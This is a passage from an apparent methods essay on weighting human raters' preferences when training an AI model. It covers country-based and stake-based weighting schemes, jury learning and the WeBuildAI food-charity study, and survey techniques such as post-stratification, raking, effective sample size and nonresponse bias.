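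A survey can publish both numbers, but a developer training one model for everybody has to pick one as the target. A respected survey's use of equal country weights doesn't justify that choice for the developer, because the survey uses them to compare countries, while the developer is deciding how one model should behave for everyone. Equal samples are harmless if each country gets its own model, as in PLURAL.

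### Allocating 1,000 raters to five countries

Suppose a developer can recruit 1,000 raters across the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and gives every rater the same weight. The number of raters from each country then determines its influence. The populations below are United Nations estimates for 2025, rounded to the nearest million.

The two middle columns adapt the European formulas. The Cambridge Compromise distributes 135 of 720 seats (18.75%) as base seats, so the Cambridge version divides 18.75% of the raters equally among the countries and the rest by population. The Power Compromise distributes 108 base seats (15%), so the Power version divides 15% of the raters equally and the rest in proportion to population raised to the power 0.8095. Neither version uses the cap on the largest country, because five countries limited to 96/720 of the raters each could fill only two thirds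 of the places.

| Country | Population (millions) | Per capita | Cambridge version | Power version | Square root | Per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,464 | 681 | 591 | 536 | 438 | 200 |
| US | 347 | 161 | 168 | 188 | 213 | 200 |
| Brazil | 213 | 99 | 118 | 136 | 167 | 200 |
| France | 67 | 31 | 63 | 72 | 94 | 200 |
| Italy | 59 | 28 | 60 | 68 | 88 | 200 |
| Influence of an Italian relative to an Indian | | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 24.8 |

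The EU's slightly higher figures for France and Italy would change no entry by more than one rater.

India has a majority of the raters under the first three rules, but under the square-root rule it needs support from raters in other countries to win a vote. The US number changes least, from 161 to 213, because the US population is closest to the average of the five. France and Italy gain most from any move away from per-capita weighting, and even the Cambridge version roughly doubles their numbers.

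Community Alignment covers the same five countries, and its shares of raters for India, Brazil, France and Italy fall between those in the square-root and per-country columns. If every rater contributed equally, an Italian would have 11 times the influence of an Indian. A developer who trains one model on this data without reweighting would be choosing a rule that favors small countries more than either European formula does.

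The per-capita column gives Italy only 28 raters, so an estimate of Italian opinion has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, compared with about seven for 200 raters. The developer could recruit 200 people in every country to learn what each population thinks, then apply per-capita weights to the answers. Unequal weights make the combined result less precise, so the best sample sizes depend on how much the developer cares about each national estimate.

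### Whether countries are the right unit

Rules that favor small countries also give a population more weight if it is divided into more countries. Subotić and Dimitrov estimate that Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia would together receive 62 seats in the European Parliament if they joined the EU during the current term. Their combined population is about 16.7 million. The Netherlands has 17.7 million people and 31 seats.

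The list of countries can be disputed. Subotić and Dimitrov assign Kosovo eight of the 62 seats, although five EU members don't recognize it as a state. Under per-country weighting, Kosovo's residents would have a full country's influence if a developer listed Kosovo separately, but only a small part of Serbia's if the developer grouped them with Serbia. This choice wouldn't change their total weight under per-capita weighting.

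Per-country and square-root weighting give more weight to a small country than to a minority of the same size within a larger country. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of Middle, so it has 10 million people, as many as Small. Per-country weighting gives Small 33.3% of the total weight and the minority 3.3%. Square-root weighting gives them 7.1% and 2.2%. Per-capita weighting gives both 0.9%. In the European Parliament, Catalonia has about 7.8 million residents and a proportional share of about ten of Spain's 61 seats, while Denmark has about two million fewer people and 15 seats. If small communities deserve extra weight because larger ones can outvote them, it's hard to see why Denmark should get it and Catalonia shouldn't.

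Stateless peoples are often harder to see in the data. Most estimates put the number of Kurds at 30 million or more, which exceeds the population of 22 of the 27 EU states. They live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, and are a minority in each. Any scheme that weights only by country counts them as part of four national populations. If the developer recruits nobody in Iran, the data leaves out Iranian Kurds along with other Iranians. If it recruits only Turkish speakers in Turkey, it may reach the right national total but miss Kurds who don't speak Turkish.

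A developer could instead divide weight by language, which it can usually detect from the prompt, and models often behave differently from one language to another. But grouping by language would put Spain and Mexico together and split Belgium between Dutch and French. It would also require a rule to avoid counting people who use several languages more than once. National weights can hide a language barrier. In India's 2011 census, about 11% of people reported that they could speak English. If a developer recruits its 681 Indian raters in English, India gets its full per-capita weight, but almost nine in ten Indians have no chance of being chosen.

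Giving each people or ethnic group its own weight would bring other problems. Somebody would have to draw up the list of groups, and many people belong to more than one. Some censuses, including France's, don't ask about ethnicity, so the groups' shares of the population may be unknown. Asking raters to state their ethnicity could put them at risk in countries that persecute minorities.

A developer can check whether country is a useful way to group raters by measuring how much of their disagreement is between countries. In the running example, where 60% of all raters prefer X, differences between the three countries account for only 10% of the variation in raters' verdicts, and the other 90% is disagreement within countries. The developer can repeat the calculation with language, region, religion or age. If one of these accounts for more of the variation than country does, balancing it within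 each country may matter more than refining the exponent used to divide weight between countries. But a small share can still matter, because the 10% in the example is enough to change the winner.

Under per-capita weighting, the developer can switch freely between these groupings, provided every person belongs to exactly one group and each group's weight matches its population. Giving small groups extra weight requires deciding which groups qualify. National borders are one convenient criterion, because population figures exist for almost every country. But the extra weight then goes to small groups that have a state, whether or not they most need protection.

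## Weighting people by how much they are affected

Weights based on population or borders stay the same for every question, even one that matters mainly to people in Small, such as how a model writes their language. Stake weighting gives people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them.

### The case for proportional power

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, which include everything that helps a life go well, not only money. Feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself entitle anyone to more power.

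On this view, equal votes are a special case that is fair when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that all elections so far have used unequal weights. Most give one group equal votes and everyone else none, while shareholders often vote in proportion to the shares they own. Towns decide local matters without asking the whole country, and individuals decide for themselves what to believe. If democracy meant equal power for all, everyone in the world would have to vote on all of these.

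They argue that letting people who are barely affected outvote someone whose home is at risk shows that person little respect. They also argue that people have more control over their lives if they have the most power over the decisions that affect them most.

The third argument is that weighting votes by how much each voter gains selects the option with the larger total gain, provided people vote for what is actually good for them. Suppose 60 people would each gain one point of well-being from Y, and 40 would each gain three points from X. With equal votes, Y wins 60 to 40. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's gain, X wins 120 to 60. This works in general because adding up the weighted votes for an option is the same as adding up the gains from choosing it.

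Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a version that can give priority to people who are badly off. In a choice between *x* and *y*, person *i* gets the weight |*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|. Here *I*ᵢ measures how well the person's interests fare under each option, and *f* is a function that can make a gain count for more when the person has less to begin with. Every option then has a single total score, so majorities can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as they sometimes do with equal votes.

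The formula requires a separate stake for each pair of options. A patient in chronic pain has a large stake in whether a chatbot gives the right dose of a painkiller, but almost none in which of two correct answers has the neater layout. A developer who gave this patient extra weight on every health comparison would overstate the patient's stake in many of those comparisons.

A developer who knows everyone's stakes may still need to ask for their preferences. As Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue, we often know roughly how much a decision affects people without knowing which option they would prefer.

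### Who measures the stakes

People disagree about what is good for a person and about how to compare one person's gains with another's. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would settle these disagreements with a theory of social justice. Angell and Huseby object that citizens disagree about justice too, and that voting is supposed to settle such disagreements. They would instead consider how many of a person's interests a decision affects, how much those interests matter to that person, and how large the effect is. This avoids choosing a full theory of justice but still requires somebody to compare interests across people.

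Angell and Huseby also argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's approach gives equal stakes to two equally well-off people even if a decision transforms one person's life and barely affects the other's. That criticism doesn't apply to the formula above, which gives more weight to the person whose life changes more.

Another worry is that rich people will gain influence because they have more to lose. Angell and Huseby answer that large sums of money don't necessarily mean strong interests. A small group of poor people who could lose a site important to their traditional way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment there. For the same reason, an AI developer shouldn't measure customers' stakes by what they pay.

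Asking people to report their own stakes invites exaggeration. Suppose the 60 supporters of Y honestly report a stake of 3 out of 10, and the 40 supporters of X report 4. Y wins by 180 to 160. If X's supporters raise their reports to 5, X wins by 200 to 180. If everybody then reports 10, the result is the same as with equal votes.

Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have proposed giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Anyone who exaggerated their stake in one decision would have less power over the others. Angell and Huseby reply that two people equally affected by a decision could still have different amounts of influence over it, merely because one of them also has power over other decisions.

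Voluntary participation is a cruder signal of how much people are affected. If a minority of 40% has high stakes and all of its members vote, it wins whenever fewer than two thirds of the other 60% vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that abstention can sometimes bring an equal vote closer to the proportional result. But people also leave feedback because they have spare time or a complaint, so a developer can't assume that those who respond have the most at stake.

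The person who measures the stakes can also change the winner. Suppose an assessor in the three-country example rates how much each person is affected and gives them a weight of 1, 3 or 10. If people in Large get 1, those in Middle 3 and those in Small 10, support for X is 40.7%. If the assessor gives people in Middle 10 instead, support rises to 50.5% and X wins.

Coarse grades still have advantages. Small exaggerations usually make no difference. The assessor also needs less private information, which Angell and Huseby warn may be difficult and intrusive to collect. The criteria are easier to publish and challenge than exact scores. Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves present proportionality as a general guideline rather than an exact mathematical requirement.

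To limit the assessor's power, a developer can have stakes assessed by people outside the company who haven't seen how each group voted. They don't need the votes, because a stake is the size of the effect on a person, not the answer that person prefers. They may still guess the likely result, so the developer should have them write down the criteria before they start. A developer that refuses to measure stakes and weights everyone equally is still judging that the differences in stakes are too small or too uncertain to count.

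### A food charity that let people choose the weights

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue matches surplus food donations with organizations such as shelters and food pantries, and volunteers drive the food to them. Staff used to choose the recipients, and 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations, partly because staff tended to think of places they had recently helped. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations to build an algorithm that recommends where each donation should go.

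Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, size, local poverty and income, access to healthy food, and how much they had received recently. The researchers used the answers to train a separate model of each person's priorities. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and compared them with the trained models. Ten thought the trained model represented them better, and five preferred their own rule.

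For each new donation, 23 individual models rank the possible recipients. The algorithm combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives more points for higher places. A staff member sees the top 12 organizations and makes the final choice.

The researchers also asked participants how much each group should count. All but one thought the weights should depend on people's roles. The table gives the average of their answers.

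| Group | Weight | Main reason participants gave |
|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% | They run the operation and know the most about it |
| Recipient organizations | 24% | Their views affect whether they accept donations |
| Volunteers | 19% | They deal with both donors and recipients |
| Donors | 11% | Their involvement ends when the food leaves |

Of the 15 people who answered, 13 gave staff the most weight. Fourteen put donors last or tied for last, and the donors agreed. The researchers divided each group's weight equally among its members, so each of the three staff members had 15.3% of the total weight. If all 23 models had counted equally, the three staff members together would have had 13%.

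Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months in 2018. It spread food more evenly than staff had. On the Gini index, where 0 means every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all, the algorithm scored 42, staff scored 68, and random allocation scored 32. The half of the organizations that received the least got about 20% of donations under the algorithm and 5% under staff. The median poverty rate in the areas served rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, while the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

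The researchers compared the algorithm with staff and with random choice, but not with the same 23 models weighted equally, so these results don't show whether the weights helped. The improvement may have come mostly from applying people's stated priorities consistently to every organization.

The weights also didn't reflect stakes alone, since participants favored staff largely for their knowledge. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extra votes for experts when people's interests conflict, and think experts should gain influence by persuading others. The people who would eat the food arguably had the most at stake, but they had no vote of their own. Recipient organizations represented them, often without a reliable way to contact them. Lee and colleagues planned to include these people in a later version.

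Letting participants choose the weights also leaves open who should choose and how much each person's choice should count. A plain average gave every participant an equal say, but a different mix of participants might have produced different weights.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning lets a developer choose, after the data have been collected, whose judgment a model should predict. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) used it to decide whether social media comments are toxic. In its data, 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments, with five ratings for each comment. Two people who rated the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether it was toxic.

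The researchers trained a model to predict how each rater would score a new comment, using the text, the rater's traits and their past ratings. The developer chooses the traits of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws matching raters at random, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries and uses the median result, so a few unusual juries have little effect.

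On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one prediction for everybody. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given raters' traits but not who they were had an error of 0.81. People with the same traits therefore differ in ways that affect their ratings, and a developer shouldn't treat a single "typical" member as representing a group.

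The researchers asked 18 online moderators to choose juries and could analyze 16 of them. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the share they had in the original data, and non-binary jurors 31.5 times. Ten of the 16 said they gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted, which comes close to weighting people by how much they are affected. On average, 13.6% of the juries' decisions differed from the standard model's. Raters had disagreed more about the comments whose labels changed than about the rest.

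Some of those changes may not have come from the choice of jury. Jury learning also predicted the average verdict of the people who had rated a comment more accurately than the standard model did, so some decisions might have changed even with the original mix of raters. Comparing two juries within the same system would isolate the effect of their composition.

The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If swapping one juror is enough, the result depends heavily on a contestable choice of jurors. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing a jury's makeup and letting outsiders try other juries. They also warn that platforms could use juries to avoid blame for their own decisions.

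Coyne places jury learning in the authority role, in which raters' verdicts count because of who the raters are. But Coyne ties that authority to random or representative selection, and a jury whose seats a developer assigns by hand may not be representative. The jurors also never see the new comments, so the verdict is only a prediction of what they would say.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) presents a method that matched or beat jury learning at predicting ratings and trained in about half the time. Both methods predict how people would rate a text, but they don't train a chatbot. To train one with a jury, a developer could predict each rater's choice between two answers and train the chatbot on the jury's verdict.

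PRISM could be a starting point because it links comparisons to raters' identities and traits. Its median of 19 comparisons per person is close to the 20 ratings that most people supplied for jury learning. But it has only 1,396 active raters, so many combinations of traits would have too few people to fill a jury. Gordon and colleagues' system blocks juries that include a group with too few raters and prompts the developer to collect more data.

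### Setting stake weights step by step

A developer can set stake weights in five steps:

1. Name the decision, including the answers that the model might give.
2. List who bears the effects, including people who don't use the model.
3. Grade how much the decision affects a person in each group, using a few broad grades and criteria fixed in advance. Multiply each grade by the number of people in the group.
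4. Set a floor, so that everyone keeps some weight even if the assessors missed their stake.
5. Publish the groups, grades and floor, along with the result under equal weights.

Suppose X and Y are two ways of writing Small's language. All 10 million people in Small use it, as do 2.9 million people in Middle and 1.4 million in Large. If the choice affects all of these speakers equally and nobody else, Large has about 10% of the total stake, Middle 20% and Small 70%. If the speakers also share the views of the other raters in their country, support for X is 10% of 30%, plus 20% of 70%, plus 70% of 60%, or 59%. The developer should check that last assumption by asking speakers in Large and Middle.

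The table shows how the result changes with the stakes. The second, third and fourth rows raise Large's share and keep the ratio of Middle to Small the same.

| Stakes | Weight of Large | Weight of Middle | Weight of Small | Support for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Small's language only | 10.0% | 20.0% | 70.0% | 59.0% |
| Large's share doubled | 20.0% | 17.8% | 62.2% | 55.8% |
| Tie | 37.9% | 13.8% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
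| Half the total stake in Large | 50.0% | 11.1% | 38.9% | 46.1% |
| 10, 20 and 70 points per person | 78.7% | 15.7% | 5.5% | 38.0% |
| Equal stakes for every person | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 33.9% |

X loses its majority once Large has more than about 38% of the total stake, so an assessor would have to misjudge the language question badly to change the winner.

In the fifth row, the assessor applies 10, 20 and 70 to the average person in each country instead of to the country as a whole. Large has 100 times as many people as Small, so it still dominates, and X loses. For Small to have seven times Large's total stake, its average person must have 700 times as much at stake as Large's. That is plausible for questions about a language that few people in Large speak, but not for most questions about how a chatbot should behave.

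The floor can change the winner too. If the developer divides 30% of the weight equally among all 1,110 million people and the rest by stakes, support for X drops from 59% to 51.5%. With a floor of 36% or more, Y wins. The developer should therefore choose the floor before seeing the votes, as it does with the grades.

### Different weights for different topics

A general-purpose chatbot answers questions about medicine, software, religion and local politics, and different people have the most at stake in each. Angell and Huseby's example of three people and three proposals shows why one set of weights can't work for every topic. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, every proposal loses by two to one. If each person has more than half the weight on the proposal that matters most to them, all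 three pass.

The three people have the same average stake, so averaging the stakes across topics would give them equal votes again. To protect a group on the questions that affect it most, the developer has to vary the weights by topic. Gordon and colleagues allow this by keeping some jury seats fixed and filling the others according to the comment. In their example, six of the twelve jurors stay the same, and the other six are women if a post mentions #MeToo.

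Topic-specific weights can make the estimates much less precise. In the three-country example, 1,000 people took part, but giving Small's 200 raters 70% of the weight makes the result about as precise as a poll of 390 equally weighted people. If Small's 600 comparisons were spread evenly over 20 topics, each topic would have only 30. The developer would need to recruit more people in Small before relying on them so heavily.

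Somebody also has to sort the prompts into topics. A question about contraception could count as medicine, religion or law, and the label could determine whose views prevail. Sorting errors could lead the model to treat similar questions differently. More topics mean more stakes to assess, publish and defend, and more chances for groups to lobby for a favorable label.

Many choices, such as whether a chatbot uses bullet points or addresses someone formally, mainly affect the user, so the proportionality principle favors letting users decide. For most other topics, a developer can start by weighting everyone equally. Stake weights can be reserved for the few topics where some people clearly have much more to gain or lose, such as how the model writes a minority language or describes a persecuted group.

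## Correcting for who took part

Whether a developer divides influence by population, country or stakes, its raters rarely match the target shares. Survey statisticians face the same mismatch in almost every sample and correct it by calculating a weight for each respondent in stages.

### Design weights and refusals

A design weight is one divided by a person's chance of selection. Meinck (2015), in *Computing Sampling Weights in Large-scale Assessments in Education*, gives the example of a researcher drawing 20 names from a bowl of 100 students' names. Each student has a one-in-five chance of being drawn, so each one drawn gets a weight of 5 and stands for five students. If the developer in the three-country example had drawn its raters at random, each rater in Large would stand for 5 million people, each in Middle for about 167,000 and each in Small for 50,000.

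Some of the people selected will refuse. Statisticians therefore divide the design weight by the response rate in the person's group, so that those who answer also stand for those who don't. Meinck imagines a country with 1,000 students in one type of school, who average 500 on a test, and 10,000 in another type, who average 600. Researchers select 100 from each, and half of those selected from the second group refuse. The final weights are 10 for the first group and 200 for the second. The unweighted average is 533 and the weighted average is 591, which is the true figure for all 11,000 students.

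This works only if the people who refuse resemble those in their group who answer. Meinck warns that a school principal might keep a weaker class out of a test. Chatbot ratings have a similar problem. In the earlier example of 900 satisfied and 100 dissatisfied users, 26% of the satisfied and 96% of the dissatisfied leave at least one rating. Dividing each group's count of raters by its rate would bring the dissatisfied group back to its true 10% of users. But the developer doesn't know how satisfied the silent users are, so it can correct only for traits that its logs record for everyone, such as language. If satisfaction is unrelated to language, correcting for language leaves the dissatisfied group at 29%.

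Design weights also require a known chance of selection, which doesn't exist for people who signed up for online work. Most developers can therefore only compare the finished pool with the population and adjust for the differences.

### Matching the pool to the population

Post-stratification sorts raters into groups and gives each rater a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. This is the inverse of the overrepresentation ratio from an audit. Orlowski, Hubbard and colleagues (2016) give an example in their guidelines for cross-national surveys. Women were 52.2% of the population in South Africa's Eastern Cape, so if they make up 54.8% of a survey there, each woman gets a weight of 52.2 ÷ 54.8 = 0.953.

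The raters in Middle need a larger correction, because women are half of the population but only 30% of the pool.

| Raters in Middle | Number | Share of pool | Share of population | Weight per rater | Prefer X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 180 | 30% | 50% | 1.67 | 56% |
| Men | 420 | 70% | 50% | 0.71 | 76% |

Without weights, support for X in Middle is (0.30 × 56%) + (0.70 × 76%) = 70%. Weighting women and men equally lowers it to 66%. This reduces per-person support across the three countries from 60.0% to 57.6%. Per-capita support falls only from 33.9% to 33.5%, because Middle has 9% of the weight under that scheme.

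Post-stratifying on several traits at once soon leaves too few raters in many combinations of traits. Two sexes, six age bands, five regions and four levels of education make 240 combinations, so Middle's 600 raters would average 2.5 per combination, and many combinations would have none. The developer would also need to know how many people in the population belong to each combination.

Raking avoids this by matching one trait at a time. Suppose half of Middle's adults are 40 or over, but only a quarter of its raters are (60 women and 90 men).

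1. Weight women by 1.67 and men by 0.71. The sexes now balance, but older raters have only 27% of the weight.
2. Multiply the weights of older raters by 1.83 and those of younger raters by 0.69. The age groups now balance, but women have 53% of the weight.
3. Adjust for sex again, then for age, and repeat until both match. After the second round, women have 50.1%.

After raking, an older woman has a weight of 2.88, an older man 1.42, a younger woman 1.06 and a younger man 0.52. Raking only guarantees that the totals for each trait match the population, so older women end up with 29% of the weight, whatever their true share of the population.

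### What unequal weights cost

Unequal weights make a result less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. The statistician Leslie Kish published the usual measure of this loss in 1965. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision, is the sum of the weights, squared, divided by the sum of the squared weights:

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*²

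For the correction by sex in Middle, the weights add up to 600 and their squares add up to about 714. The effective sample size is 600² ÷ 714, or about 504, so weighting the 600 raters reduces precision as much as losing 96 of them would. Raking on both sex and age reduces the effective sample size to about 399.

The choice of weights between countries has a larger effect. When each country's raters count equally, the formula gives the following results for the whole pool of 1,000 raters.

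| Scheme | Effective sample size | Support for X | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per person | 1,000 | 60.0% | ±3.0 points |
| Per country | 771 | 53.3% | ±3.5 points |
| Square root | 384 | 41.0% | ±4.9 points |
| Per capita | 246 | 33.9% | ±5.9 points |

Under per-capita weighting, the 200 raters in Large have 90% of the weight, so the whole pool gives little more precision than 200 equally weighted raters would. Even so, Y's lead is far larger than the margin of error. The per-country result is doubtful because X's share exceeds 50% by slightly less than its margin of error.

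These margins assume that the developer chose its raters at random within each country. If the raters volunteered instead, the margins leave out any error caused by who volunteered. In conference slides, the pollster Gary Langer (2026) quotes a warning from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that reporting a margin of sampling error for such samples is misleading.

Kish's formula also leaves out the raters' answers. Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, show how large the resulting error can be. They sampled 50 mental health organizations to estimate total spending, and gave those with more beds a higher chance of selection. Kish's formula gave an effective sample size of only eight. But organizations with more beds also spend more, so giving them a higher chance of selection improves the estimate. A formula that accounts for this gives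 an effective sample size of about 70. In the three-country example, using the actual level of support in each country raises the per-capita figure only from 246 to 262.

### Trimming and multilevel models

Trimming limits the largest weights. Orlowski and colleagues describe a rule that raises weights below the 10th percentile and lowers those above the 90th. They warn that trimming reduces random variation but can increase total error.

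Trimming isn't worthwhile for Middle. If the developer caps women's weight at 1.4 and raises men's to 0.83 to keep the total at 600, the effective sample size rises from 504 to 561. But support for X moves from 66% to 67.6%, part of the way back to the uncorrected 70%. Trimming therefore adds 1.6 points of bias and reduces the typical random error only from 2.1 points to 2.0. It makes more sense when a few raters have very large weights. The percentile rule would not change Middle's weights by sex, because 30% of the raters there share the higher weight.

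For groups with few raters, statisticians can borrow information from other groups. Multilevel regression with post-stratification does this in two steps. A model first predicts support for X among people with each combination of traits, such as older women in the north with a degree. It relies on a group's own answers if there are many, and otherwise on the pattern among people who share some of the group's traits. The statistician then averages the predictions, weighting each combination by its share of the population.

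Molefe and Clark (2015), in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, give a simple formula for combining a group's own answers with a prediction from other data. If a group has *n* raters, and a share *ρ* of all variation in answers lies between groups, the group's own answers should get a weight of *nρ* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), and the prediction gets the rest. With *ρ* = 0.025, the value they use for Swiss cantons, four raters get a weight of 9% and 100 raters get 72%. If all four raters in a group prefer X and the prediction is 60%, the combined estimate is about 64%. A group whose views really are unusual will therefore look more typical than it is until it has more raters.

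The largest use of this approach on AI preferences comes from staff at Prolific, the company through which PRISM recruited its participants. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and the UK compared 28 models. The study's multilevel model estimated how age, ethnicity and politics affected preferences, then adjusted the results to match census shares.

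Their model adds up the effects of the three traits and leaves out any additional effect of combining them. The researchers tested this using how often people declared a tie. Combinations accounted for between 7% and 50% of the differences between groups, depending on the country and the pair of traits. The highest figure was for politics and ethnicity in the UK, where only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK, so some of it may be noise. The researchers left out combinations of all three traits because nearly half had fewer than 100 observations.

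A multilevel model estimates what each group prefers but doesn't produce a weight for each comparison, so its estimates are easier to use for checking a weighted result than for training.

### Recruiting a group heavily and weighting it back down

Survey researchers often oversample small groups. *A Checklist for Assessing the Analysis Documentation* (Kolenikov, West and Lugtig, 2020) gives the example of ethnic minorities who would otherwise have too few respondents to analyze. Researchers then use weights to restore the group's proper share. Petrova and colleagues did something similar, collecting between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each of 22 overlapping groups, large and small, before adjusting the data to match the census.

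Power allocation is a simple way to decide how many people to recruit from each group. It raises each group's population to a power, as the degressive weights between countries do, but uses the result only for recruitment. The table divides 1,000 raters among the three countries this way and then applies per-capita weights.

| Allocation | Large | Middle | Small | Effective sample size, per capita | Margin of error for Small alone |
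|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (power 1) | 901 | 90 | 9 | 1,000 | ±32 points |
| Square root (power 0.5) | 706 | 223 | 71 | 842 | ±11 points |
| Equal (power 0) | 334 | 333 | 333 | 407 | ±5 points |
| The actual pool | 200 | 600 | 200 | 246 | ±7 points |

The square-root allocation reduces overall precision by about a sixth but cuts Small's margin of error by almost two thirds. The actual pool does worse than equal allocation on both measures. Recruiting 200 more people in Large would raise the pool's per-capita effective sample size from 246 to 489, whereas recruiting 600 more in Middle would add less than one.

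Molefe and Clark tested power allocation on Switzerland's 26 cantons, whose populations range from 15,000 to 1.23 million. When they weighted every canton's estimate equally and ignored the national one, a proportional sample had more than twice the combined error of equal samples. When they gave cantons priority by population, the best power allocation had 21% less error than equal samples and matched a design optimized by computer.

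Oversampling gives small groups too much influence if a later user ignores the weights. Kolenikov and colleagues cite a review of 145 analyses of a US data system on scientists and engineers. Only 55% of those analyses used the published weights.

### What weighting cannot repair

Post-stratification can't weight a group with no raters, because it would have to divide by zero. Analysts usually merge an empty group with a similar one, such as by folding women over 55 into a broader group of women over 35. A multilevel model can produce an estimate for an empty group, but that estimate comes entirely from other people's answers. In both cases the final table can look complete, so the developer should mark which groups had no raters.

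People who take part may also differ from others of the same age, sex and education, which is harder to detect. Suppose a tiny minority of women in Middle sign up for online rating work, and they prefer X 56% of the time, while other women there prefer it 40% of the time. If the men in the pool are typical, true support in Middle is about 58%. Weighting lowers the estimate from 70% to 66%, which removes only a third of the error.

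US surveys of COVID-19 vaccination show that this can happen on a large scale. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first doses. By May 2021, a survey of about 250,000 Facebook users a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses per wave, overestimated it by 14. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited at random by mail and given tablets if they had no internet access, was off by about four points.

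The Facebook survey didn't weight by education or race, which explains part of its error. Household Pulse weighted by both. People with no more than a high-school education were 14% of its respondents in March 2021 and 39% after weighting, the same as in the population. Household Pulse still overestimated vaccination, so the people who answered must have differed from others in the same demographic groups.

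Bradley and colleagues express the error of an unweighted average as a product of three terms:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*) ÷ *n*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between taking part and the answer, *N* is the population, *n* is the number of respondents and *σ* is the spread of answers in the population. With 250,000 respondents out of about 258 million adults, a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of about 16 points. The researchers calculate that the Facebook survey in April 2021 estimated national vaccination only as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would.

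Kish's formula doesn't account for this kind of error. By that formula, each wave of Household Pulse was equivalent to about 16,000 equally weighted people. When Bradley and colleagues included bias, the equivalent was fewer than 750 by May.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the Facebook survey's designers, agrees that the survey overestimated vaccination and that size doesn't guarantee accuracy, but argues that no single number can sum up a survey's quality. It puts the survey's effective sample size for deciding which places need resources in the thousands or tens of thousands per week. A biased sample can be useful for comparisons if the bias is similar everywhere. Such a sample could help a developer find out whether older people like an answer less than younger people do, but it would help less if the developer needed the overall level of support to decide between X and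 Y.

The pattern seen in the US also appeared in India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. In mid-2021, the weighted results of an online survey with a median of 25,000 respondents were off by 37 points on average, while a designed survey with a median of 2,700 was off by 14.

Most rater pools resemble opt-in panels, whose members volunteer for paid surveys. Pew Research Center (2023) compared three such samples with three panels recruited at random, using 28 facts about US adults known from other sources. The average error was 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the random panels. The gap remained after weighting on 12 characteristics, including partisanship and how often people go online. The opt-in samples had large errors for adults under 30 and for Hispanic adults, so an accurate national figure can hide a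 poor estimate for a group the developer wants to protect.

Some of the error comes from people who answer carelessly or dishonestly. In December 2023, an opt-in poll for *The Economist* reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls the poll almost certainly wrong and cites Pew's finding that "bogus respondents" plague such surveys. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* reports that very few young people denied the Holocaust when Pew surveyed a randomly recruited panel. Weighting can make the error from false answers worse. In the raked version of Middle, someone who falsely claims to be a woman over 40 gets more than five times the influence of a younger man.

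Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment no longer guarantees an accurate survey. They work for Verasight, a firm that conducts surveys both with and without random recruitment. Their argument is a reason to test every sample, including random ones. A developer can't directly check whether its raters' preferences are typical, because there is no official count of which chatbot answers people prefer. But it can ask raters a few questions with known national answers, such as whether they voted, leave these out of the weighting, and compare the weighted results with the national figures. A large error would be a warning, but a small one wouldn't prove that the raters' preferences are typical.

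Weighting also fails if the chosen categories have little to do with people's values. If 70% of both women and men in Middle preferred X, weighting by sex would leave support at 70% and still reduce the effective sample size to 504.

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested weighting where the categories did matter. They simulated a population in which half the people were quicker to call a tweet offensive, then created a pool with too few of these people and repeated their labels to restore the balance. Models trained on the rebalanced labels predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as models trained on a representative pool. For hate speech, which was rarer, rebalancing brought no clear benefit except on ambiguous tweets.

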